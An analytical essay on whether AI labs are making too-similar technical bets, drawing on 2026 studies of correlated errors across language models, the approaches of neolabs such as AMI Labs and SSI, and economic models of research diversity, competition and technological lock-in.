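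Comparing models with random guessing can overstate how alike they are, however, because some wrong answers are tempting and two models with nothing in common might both choose them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and used other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. It measured how similarly two models work by compressing their replies to a separate set of open-ended prompts, since texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed together. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum possible, shared errors averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. Different developers' models therefore fail together more than chance would predict, but by much less than the 60% figure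 suggests.

Some shared errors may also be mistakes in the tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models and found signs of shared, confident errors. But only 12 questions produced a shared wrong answer, and the result was not statistically significant. On one question, all four models chose D when the official answer was B, and the official answer could easily be wrong.

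Another way to express similarity is to ask how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. If *k* models have an average correlation ρ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

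$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similarly correlated models could not raise that figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The best single model did about as well as the whole panel.

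Other studies give similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check labels for online shopping, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used them to classify software, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models' forecasts on 568 questions. The table shows correlations between the models' errors, except for the software study, where it shows the correlation between their answers. The last effective number comes from applying Kohli's formula to the correlation.

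| Study | Panel | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages* | 5 models | 0.52 (answers) | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Models from different developers make somewhat less correlated errors than models from the same developer. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites even lower correlations between human forecasters' errors, typically 0.1 to 0.3.

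The studies don't establish that the industry is making about two bets. Kohli's formula measures how much a panel gains by averaging its votes, while the common-cause model concerns the chance that at least one lab succeeds. The two numbers happen to be close in the worked example, where the labs' outcomes have a correlation of 0.44 and Kohli's formula gives 2.0. More importantly, a shared mistake on a test need not be a shared obstacle to transformative AI. Two models may have learned the same error from the same website, and their developers could soon correct it. Models that make quite different errors could still all lack some ability that their architecture cannot provide. The studies are good evidence that developers draw on similar data and methods, but they don't measure what matters most, the correlation between labs' success in reaching transformative AI. They also cover only language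 models, so they cannot show how independent AMI Labs or SSI is.

### Whether AI-generated ideas narrow the search

Labs increasingly use AI to do AI research, which could make them more alike, since similar models may suggest similar things to try next. *IDEAFix* (2026), a test of creative problem-solving, found that models from several providers proposed similar solutions, most of them digital or technological. Better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas stayed within the same general range. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns that AI research assistants will tend to favour well-known methods and highly cited papers, and that researchers who rely on them may miss work outside the English-speaking mainstream.

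How much this matters depends on which decisions people hand over to AI agents. *Atria Dawn* reports on 769 task records from 56 people who worked on the model. In 55.4% of decisions about methods or settings, an agent proposed the option and a person chose it. For decisions about goals or scope, the figure was only 16.9%, and people made the final choice in 93.4% of cases. Most of the agents' proposals were variations on a direction a researcher had already set.

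If other labs work in the same way, AI is currently more likely to standardise how they carry out an approach than which approach they choose. The common-cause model treats each lab's execution as independent, so similar methods would add a second source of correlation. The effect would be greater if labs also let AI choose the goals. If an AI's advice had an even chance of leading the independent tenth lab back to the shared approach, the overall chance of success would fall from 28% to 24%.

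Some evidence points the other way. *Atria Dawn* reports that one agent explored much more widely when researchers steered it with their own questions and preferences, so ten labs with different staff might get different ideas from the same model. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) may be another exception, since its subtitle describes agents that carry out whole studies as "methodologically diverse", though it also reviews earlier findings that ChatGPT made individual stories better but a collection of them less varied. Agents also make more experiments feasible. Participants in the *Atria Dawn* project said they could not have completed a third of their AI-assisted tasks without AI. A small lab with an odd idea might gain more from this than a large one, since it has fewer people.

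### What the neolabs do differently

AMI Labs has made one of the clearest breaks with language models. Its founder, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants to build *world models*, which predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action. His preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. While a language model predicts the next piece of text, a JEPA turns an observation, such as a video frame, into an abstract summary and predicts the summary of another observation. The summary can leave out the glare on a cup, for example, but keep the cup's position relative to a robot's gripper. A planning program can then compare the predicted results of several movements before the robot makes one.

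Meta tested the idea with V-JEPA 2, which it trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. According to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), the resulting system completed 65% to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) introduced a later version that raised success on tasks involving physical contact from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs to 89.7%, and on tasks with long sequences of actions from 10.9% to 46.2%. These advances are still a long way from automating science or office work.

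Several efforts share the world-model approach. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs has released Marble, which generates environments that users can explore, while AMI Labs has announced no product or timetable, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*. A university in Abu Dhabi released another world model, PAN 2, in November 2026. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that PAN 2 predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, but then reconstructs what an observer would see, so that researchers can check the prediction against reality. AMI Labs could fail if abstract summaries leave out too much, and PAN 2 could fail if reconstruction is wasteful. Both would fail if predicting the physical world contributes little to general intelligence.

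SSI is harder to classify. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Sutskever said its research focuses on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", which reveals little. The company spent two years on a new line of research before Nvidia invested, and Sutskever now says it has work "worthy of scaling up", as quoted in Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. The investment is mildly encouraging because Nvidia saw the research first, but Nvidia also gains a customer. Exame reports that SSI gave no public demonstration in its first two years, so outsiders cannot tell how different its approach is.

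Flapping Airplanes is making at least two bets. The more radical one is that AI could learn from far less data. The company's founders estimate that people are 100,000 to a million times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. They may replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce errors. If they succeed, the result could work even where conventional training fails. The other bet is on using existing chips more efficiently. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reports that the company is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's processors, and eventually plans to sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies. This technology would help the labs that train language models,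 and would be worth less if language models stalled.

Core Automation, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, also wants models that need much less data, a hundredth of the current amount, and that keep learning from experience. Tworek left OpenAI because such research was no longer a priority there.

Several other neolabs stay closer to the mainstream. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, which lets customers adapt existing models, as Singh reports. Reflection AI is building an open-source model, and Periodic Labs wants to automate scientific research, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*. These labs differ from OpenAI mainly in what they offer and to whom. Their success might change who controls advanced AI, but they add little protection if language models fail. A few new labs don't belong in the count. TypeSafe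 AI says in its *Manifesto* that it is not racing towards artificial general intelligence and that today's models are already intelligent enough to transform the economy. It aims to make them easier to build into software.

The dozens of companies are betting on perhaps four approaches: language models, world models, learning from much less data, and whatever approach SSI is taking. The last two may overlap, since Sutskever has also complained that current models generalise poorly. Language models have nearly all the compute and most of the researchers, and the alternatives have mostly produced laboratory results.

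### Whether language models will be enough

The alternatives matter more when the main approach is less likely to work. If the chance that it works, *s*, is 0.2, replacing the tenth lab with an independent one raises the chance of at least one success by 8 percentage points. If *s* is 0.9, nine conventional labs already have a 90% chance of at least one success, so the replacement adds only one point.

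Experts disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Mint reported in January 2026 that a large subset of top AI researchers thought models such as ChatGPT and Claude had effectively hit a dead end and would never match human intelligence. The leading AI companies dispute this. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July. Tworek takes the milder view that current architectures can still improve but have limits. LeCun and Tworek run companies that depend on the mainstream view being wrong, while the big labs depend on it being right.

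Results from 2026 suggest that language models were still improving. By September, AI was involved in 96.5% of the tasks in the *Atria Dawn* project for which participants gave a clear answer. In four weeks, the typical number of actions agents took per human instruction rose from 11 to 28.5. However, 76% of tasks that ran into difficulty continued only after a person intervened, usually to supply missing information or diagnose the problem. World models also advanced, but Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's own circle in May showed they were still brittle.

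The sceptics could also be right about human-level intelligence but wrong about transformative AI, which need not match people at everything. Language models might help to discover the approach that replaces them, and the labs that now depend on them would then be well placed to use it. On this evidence, an *s* of 0.2 looks too low for a deadline a decade or more away, though it may be reasonable for a date next year. A shared approach therefore lowers the overall forecast by less than the first example suggested, but most of the labs are still making the same bet.

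### Shocks that would hit every lab

Labs with nothing in common technically can still fail together if they lose their funding or their chips. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 was a reminder of this, because a neolab without revenue needs investors whatever its approach. Unlike a technical dead end, such a shock usually causes only a delay, because investors return and chips become available again.

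A shared shock also tends to reduce the chance that at least one lab succeeds by less than a shared approach does. Suppose ten labs follow ten independent approaches, but there is a 20% chance that a funding collapse prevents all of them from succeeding by a given date. If each lab has a 12.5% chance of success without a collapse, its overall chance is still 10%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 59%, compared with 65% without the shared risk and 20% when the labs shared an approach. A shock would have to be very likely, or stop work for many years, to reduce that chance as much as a shared approach does.

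But the average doesn't show that a fall in AI shares is a greater danger to the neolabs than to OpenAI and Google, which have customers. The neolabs provide most of the technical variety. If a collapse closed only the independent tenth lab in the earlier example, the overall chance of success would fall from 28% to 20%.

Trouble at Nvidia could affect many labs at once because the company supplies and funds so much of the field. Its founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 amid a scandal that also drew attention to Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, according to *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Labs that use Google's chips are less exposed to trouble at Nvidia, though SSI's move to Nvidia's hardware slightly reduced that protection. Shortages could help some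 labs. Flapping Airplanes expects demand for AI to outgrow the supply of chips and data, which would make its work on efficiency more valuable while holding back developers that depend on scale.

Regulation usually affects companies less uniformly than a market crash does, because each government's rules mainly affect particular companies. American limits on chip exports restrict Chinese labs and may give their American rivals an advantage. An international ban on large training runs would be much closer to a common shock, although a lab whose method needed little compute might escape it.

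A fall in share prices is not always bad news for the technology. The reaction to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 wiped out $589 billion in market value, according to *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026). Investors were responding to signs that a strong model could cost much less than they had assumed. This was a financial shock to companies selling expensive hardware, but encouraging for a small lab trying to build transformative AI.

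## Whether rivals choose approaches that are too similar

Each lab chooses its own approach, and an approach that would make the industry more likely to succeed may still be a poor choice for any single lab.

A game between two labs shows how this can happen. Approach A has a 40% chance of working, and if it works, it works for every lab that uses it. Approach B works with probability *b*, independently of A. The prize is 1, and the labs share it equally if both succeed. If both choose A, each can expect 0.4 × ½ = 0.2. A lab that switches to B gets the whole prize if only B works and half of it if both approaches work, so it can expect

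$$0.6b+0.4b\times\tfrac{1}{2}=0.8b$$

A developer therefore gains from switching only if *b* is above 0.25. Leaving costs aside, society gains whenever *b* is positive, because the chance of at least one success rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.6*b*.

Suppose *b* is 0.2. Putting one lab on each approach would raise the chance of success from 40% to 52%. But the expected share of the prize would fall from 0.20 to 0.16 for the lab that switched to B and rise to 0.36 for its rival, which would rarely have to share the prize. Neither lab therefore switches, although each would benefit if the other did.

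### What a second success is worth

The result depends on what each lab receives when both succeed. Call this amount *s*. A lab then earns 0.4*s* if both choose A, and 0.6*b* + 0.4*bs* if it switches, so it switches when

$$b>\frac{0.4s}{0.6+0.4s}$$

| If both labs succeed | Each receives | A lab switches if *b* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| They compete until neither makes a profit | 0 | 0 |
| They split the prize, or one wins it at random | 0.5 | 0.25 |
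| Each gets as much as it would alone | 1 | 0.40 |

Fierce competition after the discovery can therefore encourage variety. In the top row, a lab earns money only when the other has failed, which is also the only time its success adds any benefit for society. In the bottom row, a lab loses nothing by copying its rival and will never choose an approach less promising than A. A winner-take-all prize belongs in the middle row, because two equally good labs on the same approach each have an even chance of winning it.

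Adding labs also makes A less attractive. If *N* labs are all on A and successful labs share the prize equally, a lab gains by being the first to switch to B if *b* is above 0.4/(0.6*N* + 0.4). This threshold is about 6% for ten labs, compared with 25% for two. If *b* is 0.2, two or three of the ten would end up on B. If *b* is only 1%, no lab would switch until there were 67 labs. A crowded field should therefore explore fairly promising alternatives by itself, but it may neglect long shots.

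### Why winning pays more than it contributes

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin studied this problem more generally in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. In their main model, two firms each choose a project from a range. Projects near the middle are conventional, and projects further out are more unusual and cost more. The closer the two projects are, the more correlated their results are. A result can represent an invention's quality or how early it arrives. Society uses only the better of the two results, *x*₁ and *x*₂, so its payoff before costs is max(*x*₁, *x*₂). The firm with the better result receives its full value, and the other receives nothing.

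This reward removes a common cause of inefficient research, which is that inventors capture too little of the value they create. But if one firm's result is worth 101 and the other's is worth 100, the winner collects 101 while adding only 1 to what society would have had anyway. Firms therefore care about beating each other even when it makes little difference to society who wins.

A firm that moves away from its rival's project makes it more likely that one will succeed when the other fails. The firm ignores the part of this benefit that goes to its rival, so it stays too close. Dasgupta and Maskin prove this in Proposition 2 for a continuous range of results, assuming a symmetric distribution. Proposition 3 covers projects that either succeed or fail. It assumes that all projects cost the same but that conventional ones are more likely to work, as A is in the two-lab game. It doesn't require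 the winner to capture the full social value, and it allows firms to dislike risk. Their formula implies that the bias shrinks towards zero as a sole success becomes more valuable relative to a shared one, which matches the top row of the table.

Proposition 4, which concerns spending, assumes that the firms' results are independent and that a firm can pay to raise its chance of success. Suppose one firm already has a 90% chance of success, and its rival can raise its own chance from 40% to 60%. The chance that at least one succeeds rises only from 94% to 96%. But if two successful firms split the prize equally, the rival's expected share rises by 11 percentage points, so it would pay up to 11% of the prize for an improvement worth only 2% of it.

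That conclusion depends heavily on the winner capturing the full value. If the winner could keep less than about 18% of transformative AI's value to society, the same rival would spend too little. Dasgupta and Maskin leave open whether competition produces too much research overall.

Their Proposition 5 finds that firms may also take too much risk. In one of their examples, a firm chooses between two projects with the same average result. One is equally likely to land anywhere from 4 to 5, and the other anywhere from 3 to 6. Its rival has chosen the narrower range. Working out the expected payoffs shows that the riskier project raises society's expected best result by 0.22 but the firm's own reward by 0.28. The extra 0.06 comes from the rival, which loses more from having its best results beaten than it gains when the riskier project does badly. If the riskier project cost an extra 0.25,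 the firm would still choose it, even though society would be better off if it didn't.

This result again assumes that projects are independent, and it requires that high results not become rare too quickly (their probability density must fall more slowly than 1/*x*). The Pareto distribution, a common model of very unequal innovation values, does not meet this condition. The argument that rivals choose projects that are too similar is therefore stronger than the argument that they gamble too much.

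### How competition can bring more variety

Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found no such bias towards similarity. In their winner-take-all model, neither firms nor society have any preference about correlation as such. Whether firms take too much risk depends on how skewed the distribution of discovery dates is and how risk-averse the firms are. Dasgupta and Maskin explain that the bias can vanish if moving projects further apart reduces their correlation without making them more expensive or less promising. Firms and society then both want the projects to be as far apart as possible. In the two-lab game, a lab chooses B if it is as promising as A, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 instead of 0.20. The disagreement is about whether unusual approaches are individually worse bets.

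Letina (2016), in *The road not taken*, modeled firms that can each try several approaches and asked how competition affects the mix of approaches they try. In the model, exactly one approach will work, and all seem equally likely to firms, so approaches differ only in cost. Every firm that tries the right one gets the innovation, and firms without it can no longer compete.

Suppose each approach has a 10% chance of being the right one. Two firms earn 20 each if neither innovates and 30 each if both do. If only one innovates, it earns 100 and the other earns nothing. A firm that tries an approach alone gains 10% × (100 − 20) = 8 on average, and a firm that joins its rival on an approach gains 10% × (30 − 0) = 3. Both firms therefore try the approaches that cost less than 3, and only one firm tries each of those costing between 3 and 8. The table also shows what happens if tougher competition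 halves the 20 and the 30, or if the firms merge and earn 60 without innovating.

| Market | Both firms try approaches costing | One firm tries approaches costing |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms | less than 3 | 3 to 8 |
| Two firms, tougher competition | less than 1.5 | 1.5 to 9 |
| One merged firm | none | less than 4 |

Tougher competition brings more variety and less duplication, while a merger reduces both variety and duplication. A company that is already doing well has less to gain from an innovation that replaces its present business. Letina finds the same pattern in general, although a merger that makes research more efficient need not reduce variety. The US Department of Justice had similar concerns in 1998 when it blocked a merger between the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. Because the government already paid for most of the companies' research, the department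 worried more about losing one of three sources of ideas than about the amount of research.

These findings conflict less with Dasgupta and Maskin's than they may seem to. Letina also concludes that firms try too few approaches in a large class of markets. Dasgupta and Maskin compare two competitors with an ideal planner, while Letina compares stronger competition with weaker. Competition may produce more variety than a monopoly would, but still too little.

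*Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity* (Farrell, Gilbert and Katz, 2002) also shows that having more companies doesn't always mean having more projects. It builds on an earlier result by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz for companies that sell identical products and compete on price. An additional project in such a market makes money only if all the others fail, no matter which companies own them, so the total number of projects doesn't depend on the number of companies. The result changes if companies compete by choosing how much to produce. In one example, the number of projects is highest with four companies, but the combined benefit to consumers and companies is highest with six.

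Farrell and his co-authors also describe how rivals can produce too much variety. If patents let the first firm to succeed on an approach shut everyone else out of it, a firm that is sure to succeed on A may also pursue B to keep it from a rival. Suppose a monopoly is worth 100, two competitors would earn 40 each, and the rival has a 30% chance of succeeding on B. Blocking the rival is then worth 30% × (100 − 40) = 18 to the firm, but society gains nothing from this second invention if it does the same job as the first. The motive disappears if success on an approach doesn't exclude others. This seems a minor concern in AI because labs have so far been unable to exclude each other from the main approach, transformers, which all the leading developers use.

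### Crowding into attractive problems

Labs also choose which problems to work on. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) argue that competition sends too many researchers to the problems with the highest returns, even when inventors receive the full value of their discoveries. Suppose solving one problem is worth 2 and solving another is worth 1. One researcher has a 40% chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 50% chance between them. Together they would produce 1.2 on average if they worked on different problems, but only 1.0 if both worked on the more valuable one. Yet when both work on the more valuable problem, each earns 0.5 on average and would earn only 0.4 by switching to the other, so both stay.

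This crowding occurs when each doubling of the researchers on a problem raises the chance of a solution by a smaller percentage than the last. If the percentage stayed the same, their basic model would produce no bias. Easy problems can bring high returns, as valuable ones can, so researchers may also flock to small improvements. In a rough calculation with very unequal problem values, an ideal allocation produces up to about 20% more value than competition does. Hopenhayn and Squintani think the losses could be much greater when researchers move from one problem to the next, because competitors rush to solve the best problems and ignore the value of leaving some for later. Patents don't help, because they reward people for solving problems but don't give anyone the right to decide who works on them.

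Researchers may crowd into the same field even when they don't duplicate each other's work. Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, points out that whoever opens a new field bears the risk, while later researchers get much of the benefit. Suppose each project in an established field is worth 1. A new field has an even chance of producing projects worth 3 or −3, so the pioneer expects 0 and gives up 1 by trying it. If it succeeds, later researchers can do projects worth 3, and if it fails, they can return to the old field. Each of them therefore gains 1 on average from the pioneer's attempt. Ten later researchers would together gain an average of 10, compared with the pioneer's expected loss of 1, but a pioneer who cares only about the value of the first project won't try the new field.

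Particle physics provides a possible example. By the late 1960s many physicists had abandoned quantum field theory for a fashionable alternative called the bootstrap model. A relatively isolated group in the Soviet Union continued to work on gauge fields, which later became central to the standard model. Mandler suggests that poor communication can be useful because it stops everybody from following the same fashion. But secrecy also wastes time. Akcigit and Liu (2013) note in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* that firms do not reveal their dead ends because they benefit when rivals work in the wrong direction, so rivals repeat failures they could have avoided. Rewarding pioneers through citations is not a sure remedy for excessive similarity either, since a new field must do well before anyone cites it, and in some cases citations would encourage too many new fields.

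### Why laggards take different paths

The models so far mostly treat rivals as equals, but a lab that is far behind has less to lose by trying something unusual. In the two-lab game, suppose the weaker lab wins only 10% of the time when both labs use A and A works. Its expected payoff from A is then 0.04, and B is the better choice if *b* is above 0.05. The stronger lab's expected payoff from A is 0.36, and it would switch to B only if *b* were above 0.45.

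*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) analyses a long race between two firms with fixed research budgets. In each period, the firms choose between two paths. They advance or fail together if they choose the same path, and independently if they choose different ones. A firm that is far ahead wants to copy its rival to protect its lead, while the firm behind wants to differ because it cannot catch up if they always advance together. Similarly, in a sailing race between two boats, the leader tries to stay on the same course as the other boat.

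If the paths are equally promising, each firm chooses at random so that its rival cannot predict its choice. If one path is slightly better, the leader chooses it more often and the laggard more often chooses the other. The leader's advantage then tends to grow, because the laggard accepts worse odds in order to be different. But if one path is much better, both firms take it. Cabral thinks strategy would be much more complicated with more than two firms.

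The same difference in attitudes to risk appears in related models. *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) gives conditions under which the leader chooses a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* finds that a follower is more likely to choose a riskier path. In *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, a later model by Cabral and Anderson, patient players play safe when far enough ahead and gamble when far enough behind, but both may gamble when neither is far ahead. A close race between leading labs would therefore not necessarily make them cautious.

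The table shows how much these answers depend on their assumptions.

| Model | Finding | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Maskin | Rivals choose projects that are too similar | Unusual projects are as cheap and promising as conventional ones |
| Bhattacharya and Mookherjee | Neither firms nor society prefer correlation as such | Unusual projects cost more or have worse odds |
| Letina | Competition increases variety, and mergers reduce it | A merger makes research more efficient |
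| Farrell and colleagues | Firms may pursue too many approaches to block rivals | Success on an approach does not shut others out |
| Hopenhayn and Squintani | Too many researchers choose high-return problems | Extra researchers help by the same proportion in crowded fields |
| Mandler | Too few researchers open new fields | Pioneers get enough credit for the work that follows |
| Cabral | A distant laggard often takes a less promising path | One path is much better than the other |

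### Evidence from software contests

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) provides unusually good evidence on whether more competitors help. It examines 9,661 programming contests on 645 problems, held by the company TopCoder between 2001 and 2007. Competitors had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The organisers divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, and each person competed mainly against the others in the same room. Room sizes usually varied between 15 and 20, partly because some people registered but did not appear. The researchers could therefore compare rooms of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for competitors' skill.

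The overall average score was 283, and each additional competitor lowered a room's average by about five points. Going from 15 to 20 competitors would lower the average by roughly 9%. The researchers attribute this to weaker incentives, since each person is less likely to win in a larger room.

Adding competitors raised the best score when the best approach was uncertain, but lowered it when the approach was fairly clear, because the loss of effort then outweighed the benefit of more attempts. The study measured uncertainty by how many areas of knowledge a problem combined. In one problem that needed only simple mathematics, 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Another combined geometry, graph theory and mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a working solution. A competitor wrote of a similar problem that "almost everybody solved it differently".

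The result supports having many AI labs when nobody knows what will work, provided the labs try different things. The programmers could not read each other's code until the time was up, whereas AI labs can study their rivals' products and papers before choosing an approach. A 75-minute contest also measures mental effort, not how companies raise more money in response to competition.

### The streetlight effect

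Knowing what has already worked can narrow a search, just as people may look for lost keys under a streetlight because they can see there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect with a model, a laboratory experiment and genetic data.

In a numerical example of their model, five people choose among five projects over two rounds. A project is worth 0 with probability 70%, 6 with probability 10% and 15 with probability 20%. Everyone who chooses a project gets its full value, and all results become public after the first round. If nobody knows anything at the start, they each choose a different project, learn what every project is worth and choose the best one in the second round. Each person earns an average of 14.6 over the two rounds, and the group has a 67% chance of finding a project worth 15.

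Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project is worth 6. An unknown project is worth only 3.6 on average, so a player who explores gives up 2.4 on average in the first round. The player's own discovery would add only 1.8 on average in the second round. Everyone therefore chooses the known project twice and earns 12. The group never finds anything better, and all the players are worse off than they would have been without this accurate information.

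In the experiment, 180 participants in groups of five searched for gems in five imaginary mountains. In some of the 720 rounds, Hoelzemann and colleagues revealed what one mountain contained. Revealing a medium-value gem reduced the share of unknown mountains that players explored by 38.6 percentage points. It also made a group 56% less likely to find the most valuable gem, although average earnings fell by only about 5%.

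Rivalry weakened the effect. When only three players could profit from the same mountain, revealing a medium-value gem still reduced exploration by about 20 points but no longer lowered earnings. When only one could profit, revealing the gem had no significant effect. These results agree with the two-lab game, in which a lab has more reason to leave A when sharing A's success is less rewarding.

The genetic data cover 3,864 diseases from 1980 to 2019. If researchers had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a major breakthrough afterwards was 16 percentage points less likely than if the early candidates had all been weak. Finding one also delayed a breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. For example, a 1982 study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of HDL cholesterol. That gene then attracted much of the research, and scientists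 didn't identify the true cause, a different gene, until 1999.

Diseases with promising early candidates might differ from the rest in other ways. Scientists can investigate some human genes more cheaply because mice have them too, and this affects which genes they examine first. The study used this to account for those possible differences and found the same result. As in the experiment, the effect was weaker where researchers faced more competition.

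Language models could have a similar effect on AI research. They work well enough that funding an untested alternative looks like a poor use of a lab's money, even if the industry would benefit from finding out whether it works. But the comparison assumes that a much better approach exists. Players in the experiment knew how common diamonds were, while the labs disagree about whether there is anything much better to find.

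### When racing lowers quality

Rivalry may encourage exploration but also make each attempt worse. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have studied this tradeoff in structural biology, where researchers race to determine the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite Hill and Stein's work as evidence that racing can reduce the quality of research. A team that spends longer improving its result risks another team publishing first.

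But scientists who finish second lose less than a winner-take-all model assumes. Hill and Stein found that follow-on projects received about 79% as many citations as similar projects that had been first. If the second lab to succeed in the two-lab game receives 79% of what the first receives, and each lab is equally likely to finish first, a lab will leave A only when *b* is above 0.37. Scientists rewarded this way have little reason to choose a less promising approach just to avoid competition, although they may still hurry to be first.

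Lower quality matters to the portfolio argument because it could reduce each effort's chance of success. A lab that rushes may abandon a good idea after a poor test, or add features to its current product instead of investigating why it fails. The structural-biology findings make this plausible for AI but cannot show how large the effect is. Rushing could also lead a lab to neglect safety, which is a separate danger from failing to build transformative AI.

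### Which AI labs have a reason to be different

The leading AI companies already sell similar products, and several earn large revenues. A company can clearly gain from succeeding even when a rival has also succeeded, so these companies have good reason to stay with language models. Cheap open-weight models could weaken that reason by driving down prices. The belief that the first company to build transformative AI will win everything would weaken it less than it might seem, because a strong lab still has a good chance of being first with the common approach.

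Weaker labs have more reason to try a different approach. A neolab with much less compute than OpenAI is unlikely to win by doing the same thing, and the more radical neolabs are behaving roughly like the lagging firms in Cabral's model. But the firms in that model have equal research budgets, while a neolab must first persuade investors to fund its approach.

Investors with stakes in several labs may help, because, ignoring cost, someone who owned both labs in the two-lab game would want one of them to try B whenever *b* is positive. Minority shareholders cannot dictate what a lab works on, but they can choose which labs to fund.

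Differences of opinion probably matter at least as much as incentives. All the calculations above assume that labs agree about the odds. If a founder thinks A has a 10% chance of working instead of 40%, switching to B is the better choice whenever *b* is above about 0.05, even if the two labs are equally strong. Yann LeCun's belief that language models are a dead end is thus enough to explain why AMI Labs chose world models, and it makes the industry more varied even if it is wrong.

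Leaders' ability to copy could undo much of this. If a large company could quickly adopt B once a smaller lab had shown that B worked, the smaller lab would have to share the prize even when it alone had backed the right approach. In the equal two-lab game, it would then expect 0.5*b* from B and switch only if *b* were above 0.40. The same threshold applies to a weak lab that would win only 10% of the prize on either approach. A lab with an unusual idea therefore needs a head start that rivals cannot easily erase, which gives it a good reason to be as secretive as SSI.

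## How one technical approach comes to dominate

The calculations so far gave each technical approach a fixed chance of working. In practice, an approach's chance of working by a given date depends partly on how many people have already backed it. Users find its faults, engineers write software for it and chipmakers design hardware around it, which makes it a better choice for the next lab. An approach can gain this advantage even if no lab has a competitive reason to copy its rivals.

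### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of how one technology comes to dominate. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that isn't necessarily the best available. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), compares this to an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, every driver has a reason to use it.

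In the model, people choose one at a time between two new technologies, A and B, and keep what they choose. Half of them, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. They arrive in random order. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a set of numbers adapted from Arthur's article. If *n*ₐ people have already adopted A and *n*ᵦ have adopted B, the payoffs are:

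| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1*n*ₐ | 8 + 0.1*n*ᵦ |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1*n*ₐ | 10 + 0.1*n*ᵦ |

At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, like a running count of coin tosses. But an S-type does better with A once 8 + 0.1*n*ₐ is greater than 10 + 0.1*n*ᵦ, which happens when A is more than 20 adopters ahead. From then on both types choose A, and its lead can only grow. Arthur's term for this state is *lock-in*. One possible run looks like this:

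| Adopters so far | A | B | S-type's payoff from A | S-type's payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| 60 | 35 | 25 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 57 | 43 | 13.7 | 14.3 |
| 139 | 80 | 59 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| 239 | 180 | 59 | 26.0 | 15.9 |

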